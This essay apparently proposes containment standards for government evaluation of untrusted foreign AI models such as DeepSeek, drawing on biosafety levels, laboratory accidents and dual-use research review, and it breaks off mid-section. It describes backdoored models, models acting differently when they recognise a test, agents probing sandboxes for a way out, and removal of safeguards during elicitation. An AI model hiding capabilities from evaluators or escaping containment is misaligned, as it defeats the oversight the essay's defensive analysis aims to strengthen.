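# Containment Standards for Government Evaluation of Untrusted Foreign AI Models

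## Why governments test AI models they do not allow in ordinary use

Containment, in AI testing, is the set of technical and organisational measures that keep a model under test from affecting anything outside the test. Government laboratories sometimes test models that their own government has banned. In July 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove products made by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, from their systems. The order became public only in October (Nagle, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, 2026). But the US government also tests DeepSeek's models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office renamed in 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The office compared three DeepSeek models with four American systems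 on 19 sets of test tasks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

A ban on official devices leaves everyone else free to use a model, so a government may still need to test it. When Australia imposed such a ban on DeepSeek in February 2025, its cybersecurity envoy, Andrew Charlton, said that the product would still be available on private devices, as InnovationAus reported in *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. The Cross-Border Data Forum, which publishes work on data law, notes that adoption has sped up worldwide despite the bans. A government that has to advise banks or power companies about such a model, or judge how far a rival country's developers have got, needs evidence from tests.

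In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave these reasons for testing advanced models, whoever makes them: tests prepare the state for emerging risks, and state testers can draw on national security knowledge. It thought a test could give a snapshot of what a system can do and where it is weak, but that the science was too young to certify any system as safe.

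### How a test runs

A trained model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. DeepSeek lets anyone download the weights of its main models, which makes them open-weight models. It also offers hosted models, which run on servers the user doesn't control and exchange text with the user over a network. A laboratory can therefore often get the same model in either form, and what can go wrong depends a good deal on which form it chooses.

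If the laboratory downloads the weights, it can load them onto its own machine and use a test harness (the software and controls that run, limit, record and score the model) to give the model tasks. AISI wrote much of the software for one harness, called Inspect, and distributes it for free. Some tasks are plain questions. Others turn the model into an agent: the testers give it tools, such as a command line or a browser, and let it work on a task over many steps. AISI often uses a format from hacking contests, in which the agent must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. The harness can score this automatically by checking whether the agent produced the flag.

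An agent with a command line can do anything that command line allows, so testers put it in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that limits what a program can reach. An air gap goes further by removing every network connection between the test system and less trusted networks.

A model may fail a task because it is incapable or because the testers prompted it badly. Testers therefore try to draw out the most that a model can do, which is called elicitation. According to the AI Security Institute, its staff may train the model further on the kind of task in question, bypass the developer's safeguards, or add software that gives the model internet access. These methods make sense for learning what a determined attacker could get out of the model, but they also make the laboratory copy more dangerous than the public version.

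### Four hazards

Testing an untrusted model carries four separate hazards. They travel in different directions, which is why no single barrier stops them all.

Whoever prepared a model's files may use them to attack the laboratory computer that loads them. Some formats for storing a model can carry program code along with the numbers, and that code can run as soon as someone opens the file. This risk does not depend on the model's abilities, because the attack can finish before the model has answered any questions.

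A model may also hide behaviour from the people testing it. Its developer, or someone who tampered with its training, may have given it a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Researchers have planted backdoors in experimental models to study them. Or the model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Before it took its present name in February 2025, AISI wrote of concerns that systems "might be manipulated to fail specific evaluation tasks in future". Hidden behaviour can make the evaluation report wrong and so harm whoever relies on it, even if nothing else leaves the laboratory. Containment does not prevent this and may make it slightly worse, because a machine with no internet access and a row of artificial tasks looks very much like a test.

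Another hazard is an agent that acts on systems outside the test and harms bystanders who never agreed to take part. This kind of damage is no longer speculative. In July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, after a hack by what Baeza Garcia, in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026), called a rogue model. The hazard grows with the model's skill and the tools testers give it, so good elicitation makes it worse.

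The last hazard is a leak to the developer. If the laboratory tests a hosted model, every question and any official document that a tester pastes in go to the company that runs the server. Governments have emphasized this danger when banning models. The US government complained of "multiple threat vectors", including servers in China and the chance that China could obtain sensitive data, as Chan reported in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (2026). The laboratory's questions are also sensitive, because a developer that has seen them can train the next model to pass. They may also reveal what the government is worried about. AISI points out that working out how a model could contribute to serious harm often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors and their methods.

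Running a model's weights in-house does not make the model safe. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that when ordinary users self-host, their data stops flowing across borders, but any weaknesses in the weights remain. *DeepSeek and the China data question*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likewise treats online use and local deployment as different but overlapping risks.

Testers face a sharper trade-off between downloading a model's weights and using the hosted version. Downloading the weights stops data from leaking to the developer but introduces the risk that the files are unsafe. Using the hosted version avoids the files, but it rules out an air gap, and the developer can change the model during the test without telling anyone. With a hosted agent, the model's decisions come from a server abroad, and the resulting commands run on a machine inside the laboratory. The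 sandbox therefore has to protect against whoever controls that server as well as the model.

### Untrusted is not the same as dangerous

An untrusted model is one whose maker, training or files the evaluator cannot vouch for, however capable the model is. A weak model can still be untrustworthy. According to CADE, CAISI found DeepSeek's models both weaker than the American systems and easier to turn to malicious ends. Models outside the bans on Chinese AI can also be dangerous. The rogue model of July 2026 came from OpenAI, an American company.

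Official rules for deciding which models are a concern tend to consider either capability or origin and overlook the other. In its first year, AISI selected models that were likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using training compute as a rough guide. It acknowledged that this could miss other systems that pose a risk. A mediocre foreign model in a file containing malicious code would be one example. The American bans depend on who made a model, or on its maker's location and ownership, regardless of the model's capability.

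Neither approach establishes how much containment a particular test needs. A weak model from an unknown maker needs a clean machine with nothing sensitive nearby, while a very capable agent from a familiar company needs a sandbox that can withstand attempts to escape, even if nobody doubts its files. DeepSeek's nationality is enough to decide procurement, but it is only one factor in designing a test.

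Once a model's weights are public, anyone can download them and nobody can recall the copies, so containing the laboratory's copy does not restrict access to the model. Containment still protects the laboratory's own computers and other people's systems that an agent might reach. It also protects the validity of the test, since an agent with open internet access might look up the answers.

Even when a model's weights are public, a laboratory should tightly secure whatever it adds. If testers remove the model's safeguards or train it further in a dangerous skill, the altered copy at first exists only on their machines. So do their unpublished test questions and their notes on which elicitation methods worked.

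### What the bans say about testing

Bans on DeepSeek are now common. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) lists restrictions on government devices in Australia, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Canada and four European countries, as well as a patchwork of American ones. Most of the texts deal with procurement and staff phones, but their exemptions are more relevant to testers.

Australia's exemption from its DeepSeek ban is narrow. On 4 February 2025, Stephanie Foster, the secretary of the Department of Home Affairs, directed federal entities to prevent the "access, use or installation" of DeepSeek products and to remove any they found. Foster cited the company's extensive collection of data and the exposure of that data to orders from a foreign government. InnovationAus reports that an agency can seek an exemption only if it does national security or regulatory work, including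 compliance and policing. The 2023 ban on TikTok was looser because an agency's own chief security officer could approve use for a legitimate business reason. The reported DeepSeek exemption does not mention testing, so a government laboratory would have to argue that its evaluation counts as a national security or regulatory function, which seems a reasonable argument.

That direction is still listed in the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*. A broader direction from October 2025 requires agencies to remove everything on a central deny list, which includes DeepSeek, TikTok and the Russian security company Kaspersky, according to iTnews's *Home Affairs streamlines risk vetting for gov tech suppliers*. The broader direction also allows exemptions for "legitimate business reasons", such as regulatory functions, according to Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs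 updates Protective Security Policy Framework* (2025).

Two Australian states have more detailed rules. The South Australian Government, in a ruling that follows the federal one, requires any exemption to be limited in time and to come with mitigations. It also excludes from the ban open-source language models that an agency runs locally on a government system, with mitigations in place, "where the entire codebase is available for inspection". The Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* makes the same exclusion. A state laboratory that downloads DeepSeek's weights may therefore not need an exemption. The reference to inspection is odd, though, because an expert can read the program that runs a model, but nobody can check for a backdoor by reading through the billions of numbers that make up its weights.

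Victoria's guideline also sets rules for how exempt staff handle the product, and it comes closest of all these texts to a containment procedure. Staff may install DeepSeek only on a separate, standalone government device with no access to services that hold official or classified information. They may enter only public information and must log in through a generic or specially approved email account. They must store the device securely, away from sensitive conversations, and delete the product when they no longer need it. These rules are good protection against leaks to the developer, but they were written for regulators and police who need to open an app, and they don't address an agent that might act on other people's systems.

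American defence law, by contrast, explicitly lists testing as a reason to waive a ban on AI models. Section 1532 of the annual defence act, which Congress passed and the president signed in December 2025 according to the legal publication Lawfare, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require the removal of DeepSeek's AI from the department's systems. The ban covers "any artificial intelligence" from DeepSeek or from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it, with no exception for copies that run locally. Contractors may not use it in their defence work either. But the Secretary can waive the ban case by case for purposes that include scientifically valid research and "evaluation, training, testing, or other analysis needed for national security", according to the text that AGORA reproduces as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

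What must a tester with a waiver do to keep the model contained? The section requires the Secretary to take "such steps as the Secretary considers necessary" against the risks, and that is all. (The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the section as also banning systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally. The enacted text is softer: for companies other than DeepSeek and High Flyer, the Secretary only has to consider issuing guidance.)

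A companion provision for the intelligence agencies requires more. It gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to develop standards for removing the DeepSeek application from national security systems, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. Those standards must include exceptions for national security purposes and research, along with "risk mitigation standards and guidelines" for anyone who relies on an exception. The law therefore called for written handling rules by about February 2026, but the section does not require the Director to publish them. The rules concern DeepSeek's application and services rather than every copy of its weights.

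The civilian order of July 2026 covers most of what remained. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the order applies to 102 agencies, but found no public sign that any of them had been using DeepSeek in working systems. The order also covers outside products built with DeepSeek's technology, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). It does not apply to national security systems, and agencies can request exceptions. CAISI, which tests DeepSeek for the government, is part of the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, so on its face the order covers CAISI, which presumably needs an exception to continue testing.

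A broader bill, the *No Adversarial AI Act*, would cover all AI from countries that US law treats as adversaries. Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters introduced it in June 2025. A federal council would list such AI, and agency heads would review the listed products and consider removing them. An agency head could approve an exception for "evaluation, training, testing, or analysis" after written notice to the White House budget office and two committees of Congress. The bill went to committee and has apparently gone no further.

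The bill would require notice to Congress of each exception but no steps to reduce the risk, whereas section 1532 of the defence act requires such steps but no notice to anyone. A rule requiring both would not be hard to write.

None of these exemptions requires testing. That instruction comes from *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. It assigns CAISI to assess adversaries' AI systems for security weaknesses and foreign influence, including possible backdoors. CADE calls this a mandate and presents the DeepSeek comparison as a product of it. "Mandate" is slightly strong, since the plan recommends policy actions to the administration's own agencies and lacks the force of a statute. The plan specifies who should test these models and what to look for, but leaves CAISI to decide how to contain them.

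## Biosafety levels: matching containment to hazard

For decades, microbiologists have had to decide how much containment a piece of work needs, the same kind of decision that America's AI plan leaves to CAISI. Their main American guide is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes with the National Institutes of Health. The first edition came out in 1984 and the current one in 2020. The manual describes four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, each of which keeps the measures of the level before it and adds more. This is graded containment, in which measures get stricter as the assessed hazard rises.

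### The four levels

*Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), by ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals, lists most of what each biosafety level adds.

| Level | Organisms | Practices | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well understood, and not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Hand-washing, no eating or drinking, care with needles, decontamination of surfaces and waste | Gloves, laboratory coats, eye protection | Open benches, a sink |
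| BSL-2 | Linked to human disease, with moderate risk | Limited access, an occupational health programme | A biosafety cabinet for any work that may splash or create an aerosol | Self-closing doors, an eyewash station |
| BSL-3 | Able to cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | Controlled access; live material leaves only inside two containers | A cabinet for all live material, solid-front gowns, respirators where needed | Two self-closing doors in a row, air that flows inward, yearly performance tests |
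| BSL-4 | Often fatal and spread through the air, with no vaccine or treatment | A change of clothes on entry, a shower on exit, daily checks of containment and life support | Full-body suits with their own air supply | Airlocks, a sealed inner shell, separate ventilation |

A biosafety cabinet is a ventilated enclosure that filters contaminated air and keeps it away from the worker. In BSL-4 laboratories that rely on cabinets instead of suits, staff do all their work with infectious agents inside a completely enclosed Class III cabinet, according to ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a page from the US health department.

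Most BSL-1 precautions are routine, but they still apply at BSL-4, because an airlock doesn't protect a worker who sticks a needle through a glove. BSL-4 also covers relatives of the most dangerous organisms when nobody yet knows how easily they spread, so uncertainty about an organism raises its containment level.

### The work counts as well as the organism

The biosafety level depends on the planned work as well as the organism, so the table should not be used as a simple lookup. The manual's core principle is "protocol-driven risk assessment", where a protocol is the written plan for an experiment. The manual also states that no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions. CDC training material lists four factors that determine the level: how infectious the organism is, how severe the disease is, how easily it spreads, and "the nature of the work conducted".

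The sixth edition divides the assessment into six steps. Staff first identify the hazards of the organism, then those of the procedure. They choose a biosafety level and any extra precautions, and review the choice with a biosafety professional and the institution's biosafety committee. They then check that staff are competent and the equipment is sound, and revisit the assessment regularly. According to Michigan Tech's *Biosafety Levels for Management of Biological Organisms*, the laboratory's director has the main responsibility, with help from the committee.

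The same organism can therefore need different levels. *Burkholderia pseudomallei* is a soil bacterium that causes a dangerous infection called melioidosis. ABSA International notes that the manual recommends BSL-2 for starting cultures from patient samples that might contain it, but BSL-3 for most handling of contaminated samples. The manual recommends BSL-2 for West Nile virus, with a risk assessment if the work involves an extremely concentrated stock or may create an aerosol. ABSA International also records that one strain of tick-borne encephalitis virus can be handled at BSL-3 if the staff at risk have been vaccinated.

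The World Health Organization (WHO) went further in 2020 and stopped organising its manual around fixed levels. Earlier editions sorted organisms into risk groups and laboratories into biosafety levels, both numbered from one to four. Many readers assumed the two scales matched, so that a group 3 organism always needed a level 3 laboratory. This ignored the procedure being done and the skill of the staff. It could also lead a poor country to spend money on a high-containment laboratory for tests that didn't need one. WHO argues that flexibility lets laboratories make the best use of limited resources. It gives the example of COVID-19, where people run rapid tests outside laboratories but growing the live virus requires much stricter measures.

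The fourth edition of WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* has three tiers instead: core requirements for every laboratory, heightened control measures for riskier work, and maximum containment measures for the most dangerous work. This is a modest change from the old levels. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* matches the old BSL-2 and BSL-3 to the heightened tier and BSL-4 to the maximum one. The main difference is that a laboratory in the heightened tier picks the measures its own assessment calls for, without having to adopt a whole package.

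Fixed levels are easier to inspect than risk assessments. An inspector can check whether a room has two self-closing doors, but needs expertise and time to judge whether a risk assessment was any good. Fixed levels are also easier to teach and easier for outsiders to understand. A government that wants to reassure the public about its AI laboratory might reasonably prefer a few named levels for that reason, as long as it considers the test as well as the model when choosing a level.

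### Permission, vetting and inspection

CDC states explicitly that the American manual is advice, not a regulation. The law adds a licensing system, the Federal Select Agent Program, for the organisms and toxins that could do the most damage. CDC runs the program jointly with the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture.

Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must register before it may hold a listed agent. Each person must pass a security risk assessment, which includes an FBI background check, before getting access. Government inspectors visit the laboratory, which must report any theft, loss or release. The programme publishes totals for registrations, assessments, inspections and reported incidents, as APHIS's *Publication of the 2024 Annual Report of the Federal Select Agent Program* explains.

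In its report on 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program (2025) said it had denied 18 people access. Newer figures, from June 2026, cover only the handling of inspection reports. In 2025 the programme issued 164 final reports to laboratories, taking 19 business days on average and meeting its 30-business-day target for 88% of them. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) notes that a lapse in funding hit both parent departments that year. Prompt reports matter because laboratories can't fix problems they don't know about, but these figures don't show whether the laboratories themselves are getting better or worse.

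### Pirbright: a leak through the drains

On 3 August 2007, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which is highly contagious among cattle, sheep and pigs, began in Surrey, England. The virus was a laboratory strain called O1 BFS. According to *Foot & Mouth outbreak linked to process failings* (Raleigh, 2007), all three occupants of the nearby Pirbright site were working with the strain. They were the government-run Institute for Animal Health and two companies, Merial Animal Health and Stabilitech. British rules placed the virus in the highest containment category for animal diseases.

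Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, investigated the outbreak. In its *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007), chief executive Geoffrey Podger said that live virus could have entered the site's drains, and the regulator thought it likely that contaminated waste water had then leaked into the soil. Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007) lists the causes as broken drainage pipes, heavy rain and an absence of biosecurity measures. The Scientist's *UK identifies foot and mouth source* (2007) reported that Podger also criticised poor control over the movement of people and vehicles, which gave contaminated soil a way off the site.

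The investigators thought the virus had probably entered the drains from Merial's buildings, though they couldn't be certain which laboratory was responsible. Yet Merial had met its duty to treat its waste before sending it to the institute for final treatment. Under this arrangement, the pipe between the two could carry live virus on an ordinary working day. The pipe was therefore part of the containment and needed the same maintenance as a laboratory airlock.

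Raleigh reports that the outbreak severely affected British livestock farming as a whole. It led to reviews by Spratt (2007) and Anderson (*Foot and Mouth Review 2007*). The government accepted all 26 of Anderson's main recommendations, according to Defra's *Government response to Anderson review of 2007 Foot and Mouth outbreak* (2008).

An AI laboratory has connections that can undermine containment, as drains can in a biological laboratory. Test logs have to leave, software updates have to come in, and several teams may share a storage system. Even an excellent sandbox may be connected to a neglected server that nobody counts as part of the test.

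### Anthrax at CDC: a sample that should have been dead

The physical containment worked in the American case. On 5 June 2014, a scientist at CDC in Atlanta prepared extracts from eight dangerous bacteria, including the one that causes anthrax, under BSL-3 conditions. The extracts were for a machine that identifies bacterial species quickly, according to CDC's *Report on the potential exposure to anthrax*. The preparation was supposed to kill the bacteria so that colleagues could handle the extracts with fewer precautions.

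Some of the anthrax may have survived. ABC13's *75 Potentially Exposed to Anthrax in CDC Breach* reported that two laboratories not equipped for live anthrax used the samples from 6 to 13 June. Workers there didn't wear full protective gear because they believed the samples were harmless, and some of the work may have put spores into the air. Staff discovered the mistake only when they gathered the samples for destruction and found live bacteria.

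The BSL-3 laboratory had not used validated procedures, according to CIDRAP's *CDC probes anthrax exposure at its research labs*. Nobody had shown that the method reliably killed anthrax before people relied on it for their safety. CDC first estimated that about 75 people might have been exposed. ISHN's *CDC director releases after action report on recent anthrax incident* reported that CDC later judged exposure "extremely unlikely", halted the laboratory's work with select agents and set up a single point of accountability for laboratory safety across the agency.

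CDC spoke of disciplinary action, and the scientist's error mattered. But people make errors in every laboratory, and this one went uncaught because the transfer relied on a belief about the samples that nobody had properly tested. The sixth edition of the manual, published six years later, added an appendix on inactivation and verification, and more detail on moving samples from BSL-3 to lower containment.

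CDC was also in an awkward position because it both ran laboratories and regulated them. It reported the incident to APHIS, its partner in running the Select Agent Program, and APHIS produced its own findings. That August, CDC publicly described its response and the results of an internal investigation into a separate accident with H5N1 bird flu.

### What carries over to AI

No official body has said that AI laboratories should copy biosafety levels, so applying them to AI is an analogy. The most useful part is probably the rule that hazard depends on both the organism and the procedure. In AI evaluation, the organism corresponds to the model, including where it came from and who has handled its files, and the procedure corresponds to the test and the tools it involves. Official AI rules tend to be based on a model's capability or its nationality, which is like choosing a laboratory by the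 organism's risk group alone.

Requiring certification before work begins also transfers well to AI evaluation. A laboratory must register before it acquires a select agent, and a BSL-3 facility must pass performance tests every year. A government could require someone from outside the testing team to check the sandbox before a model goes into it. Yearly checks would be too rare, because software changes far more often than a laboratory building does, and one altered setting can undo the sandbox's isolation. The check should be repeated after every significant change.

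Incident reporting does too, provided that the report goes to another body. A state AI institute that investigates its own accidents lacks the outside scrutiny that CDC got from APHIS. The defence act's waiver for testing DeepSeek imposes nothing like the registration, inspection or reporting required of a laboratory that keeps anthrax.

The analogy is weaker for barriers, because a pathogen does not plan. Once engineers confirm that the air in a BSL-3 room flows the right way, they can focus on wear and accidents. An AI agent pursuing a task, however, may try one route after another until something works. A barrier that almost never fails by chance can still fail quickly when an agent searches for a way through, so testers need to attack their own sandbox as well as inspect it.

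Biologists have some experience with adversaries that plan, because a staff member could be one. The US manual has a section on biosecurity, meaning protection against loss, theft and deliberate misuse. It covers personnel vetting and reliability, cybersecurity and control over materials. Biosecurity is a better comparison for an AI agent than the airlock. A laboratory can treat the agent as an employee it doesn't trust, giving it only the access the job requires and observing its work. The comparison has limits, since nobody can run a background check on a model, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only while it is being tested.

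Another difference is that a biological laboratory usually knows which pathogen it will handle. It can look up anthrax in the manual before the sample arrives. A new model may be tested precisely to find out how dangerous it is, so evaluators have to choose the containment before they have that evidence. A workable default is to start strict and relax later, following the BSL-4 rule for poorly understood relatives of known deadly pathogens.

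Starting with strict containment slows the work, and a tightly isolated agent may fail at tasks it could manage with more freedom. A few poor scores are also not enough to justify relaxing the measures later. CDC staff relaxed their precautions because they believed, without proof, that a sample was dead, and a belief that a model is weak can be just as unproven.

Keeping the foot-and-mouth virus inside Pirbright protected farms that didn't have it, but many people already have copies of a published model. This also makes an accident harder to trace. The strain led investigators to Pirbright, but thousands of people may have an identical model file, so investigators would need good logs to determine whether an attack came from the government's copy.

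### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

In September 2023 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on biosafety levels. They are the best-known attempt to bring the biosafety approach into AI. Once a model passed a capability threshold, the company would have to apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic also promised to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

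At first, an AI Safety Level (ASL) could describe either a model or a set of safeguards, which made the two easy to confuse, as WHO had found with risk groups and biosafety levels. Anthropic separated them in October 2024 and kept the term for safeguards. It activated ASL-3 for some models in May 2025 but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were released before the trials finished. The company also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. Laboratories that meet the top biosafety standard, BSL-4, already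 exist, but a RAND report cited by Anthropic called the top security standard for model weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in December 2026, keeps ASLs as labels for safeguards already in use. For future models, it drops the fixed lists of controls as "overly rigid" and focuses on the argument a developer should make that the risk is acceptable. This resembles WHO's move but deserves more suspicion, because Anthropic was loosening rules it would have had to follow itself. The difficulty with thresholds is still believable, and a government testing a foreign model will usually know less about it than Anthropic knows about Claude.

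ASLs would not have solved the government's problem in any case. They protect the public from misuse or theft of a model that the developer built itself, but do little to protect a laboratory that downloads model files from a developer it doesn't trust.

### One model, two tests

Suppose a government laboratory downloads an open-weight model and first gives it a fixed list of questions. The files might compromise the computer that loads them, and the answers might mislead the testers, but the model cannot act on anyone else. A separate machine with no network connection and no sensitive data would address most of the danger, if staff check whatever they transfer from it.

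A small change in procedure can change the containment a test needs. Some coding tests score an answer by running the program the model wrote. This turns the model's text into actions on the laboratory's computer, much as shaking a flask can turn a liquid into an aerosol. The program needs its own sandbox, even though the testers may still think of the exercise as a list of questions.

If the laboratory then gives the same model a command line and asks it to break into a practice network, the hazard changes even with the same weights. The agent needs targets built for the test, with no route to real ones and no access to working passwords. Before starting the agent, staff should confirm from inside the sandbox that outside connections fail. Someone with the authority and means to stop the run should watch it, and the harness should cap its time and computing power. If the test requires internet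 access, the laboratory needs a new assessment, because that access would remove one of its main barriers. AISI has its own isolation categories for its tests.

If the testers remove the model's safeguards or train it further in hacking, the laboratory must also guard the altered copy against theft. Whether to create such a copy is a separate decision. In biology, reviewers make that kind of decision before an experiment begins.

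## Dual-use research review: deciding which experiments may run and be published

Dual-use research is work done for a legitimate purpose that someone else could use to cause harm. Much microbiology fits that description, so US officials use a narrower term, "dual-use research of concern", for life sciences work that someone could turn into a serious threat with little or no modification.

Good containment isn't enough to decide whether such an experiment should go ahead. A BSL-4 laboratory may hold a new virus safely for decades while anyone can read how to make it in a journal article. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) therefore aimed to limit misuse of "knowledge, information, products, or technologies" as well as to manage the organisms themselves. Containment also fails sometimes, as it did at Pirbright, and the damage is worse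 if the experiment has made the organism more dangerous.

### The H5N1 dispute

By 2011 the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from one person to another. Two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to know whether that could change. Each produced a form of the virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for humans in flu research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both projects. The scientists argued that health officials could watch for the same genetic changes in wild viruses.

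Fouchier's group sent its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's sent its paper to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not enforce this. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments, which ended up lasting about a year.

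The board's plan depended on getting the full papers to the scientists and health officials who needed them, and nobody found a workable way to do that. Someone would have had to decide who qualified and then stop those people from passing the details on. A WHO meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The board met again at the end of March and changed its mind. The researchers had revised their papers and explained them better. Fouchier, for example, made clear that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it. Early accounts had led many people to believe they had. The board concluded that the revised papers didn't appear to give information that would immediately enable misuse, and it had heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help surveillance. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes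 to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods.

Whichever recommendation was right, the review came too late. The viruses already existed, the papers were written, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference, so the reviewers could only decide how much to publish. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* traces the American rules on enhanced pathogens back to these publications. The later rules moved the main decision to when a scientist applies for funding.

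### The May 2024 procedure

The most detailed version of that approach is the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which divided the work into two categories. Category 1 covered experiments on listed dangerous agents if experts would expect the experiment to produce one of nine outcomes (such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment) and the result would count as dual-use research of concern. Category 2 covered work likely to produce or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

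The lead scientist first had to identify the dual-use concern and flag it in the funding proposal. If the agency considered funding the project on its scientific merit, a review committee at the scientist's institution checked the scientist's classification of the research. The committee needed at least five members, and anyone involved in the project or with a direct financial interest in it had to recuse themselves. The committee then worked with the scientist to assess the risks and benefits and draft a risk mitigation plan.

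For Category 1 work, the funding agency decided whether the benefits justified the risks. Category 2 work also went to a department-level panel, whose members could not report directly to the head of the office that might fund it. The panel had to find that there were "no feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods" that carried less risk. It also had to find that the team could respond to accidents and that the work was ethically justifiable.

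The mitigation plan covered how the team would do the experiment and communicate the results, so publication was considered before work began. The institution had to review the plan at least once a year, keep account of any agent the work produced, and destroy the agent when it was no longer needed. If an ordinary project unexpectedly came to fit either category, the scientist had to stop and report it.

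Under the policy, the institution had 90 days after classifying the work to submit a plan, and the agency aimed to finish its own review within another 90 days. During an emergency, a department head could suspend the whole process for research on a particular agent, for 180 days at a time.

### The policy in force in December 2026

American laboratories had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also called for suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful in one of seven listed ways. Two days later, NIH withdrew its notice on carrying out the 2024 policy,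 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, is the policy in force as of December 2026. ASPR confirms that it replaces the 2024 policy. The replacement came more than ten months after its deadline.

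The biggest change is that the new policy bans federal funding for any experiment that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The 2024 policy let officials approve dangerous work if they thought the benefits justified it. The new policy covers biological agents in general, not just those on a list. Work that only might achieve such an outcome goes to a single independent review body for the whole government, which should give its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in an expedited case.

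In 2026 the mitigation plan must show how the team will change the experiment to prevent the dangerous outcome, whereas in 2024 it set the conditions under which dangerous work could go ahead.

Enforcement is much tougher. Scientists must declare in writing whether their work is covered, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A scientist whose work unexpectedly falls under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

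Much of this review system may not be operating yet. The policy called for the review body by mid-October and guidance from funding agencies by mid-November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects paused until NIH sets its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, described researchers as still waiting for those requirements. The 2024 procedure is no longer in effect, and although its replacement is official policy, it has no working route to approval as far as NIH's researchers can tell.

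Neither policy does much about AI. The 2024 policy encouraged but did not require institutions to review computer models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous pathogen. The 2026 policy bans purely computational work only if it involves a foreign "entity of concern", a term it defines by where the research takes place and who does it abroad. An American laboratory testing downloaded Chinese model weights in the United States seems to fall outside that definition. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government chose to monitor AI in biology through a new interagency group instead of refusing to fund it. The 2026 policy would apply if testers planned to create or modify a dangerous organism from a model's design. It doesn't cover tests of hacking ability.

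### Removing a foreign model's safeguards

Suppose a government laboratory downloads a new open-weight foreign model that refuses most questions about biological weapons and hacking. The testers propose to remove those refusals from a copy and measure what it can do. No dual-use policy requires them to ask anyone's permission, so this section applies the review procedure for biological research by analogy.

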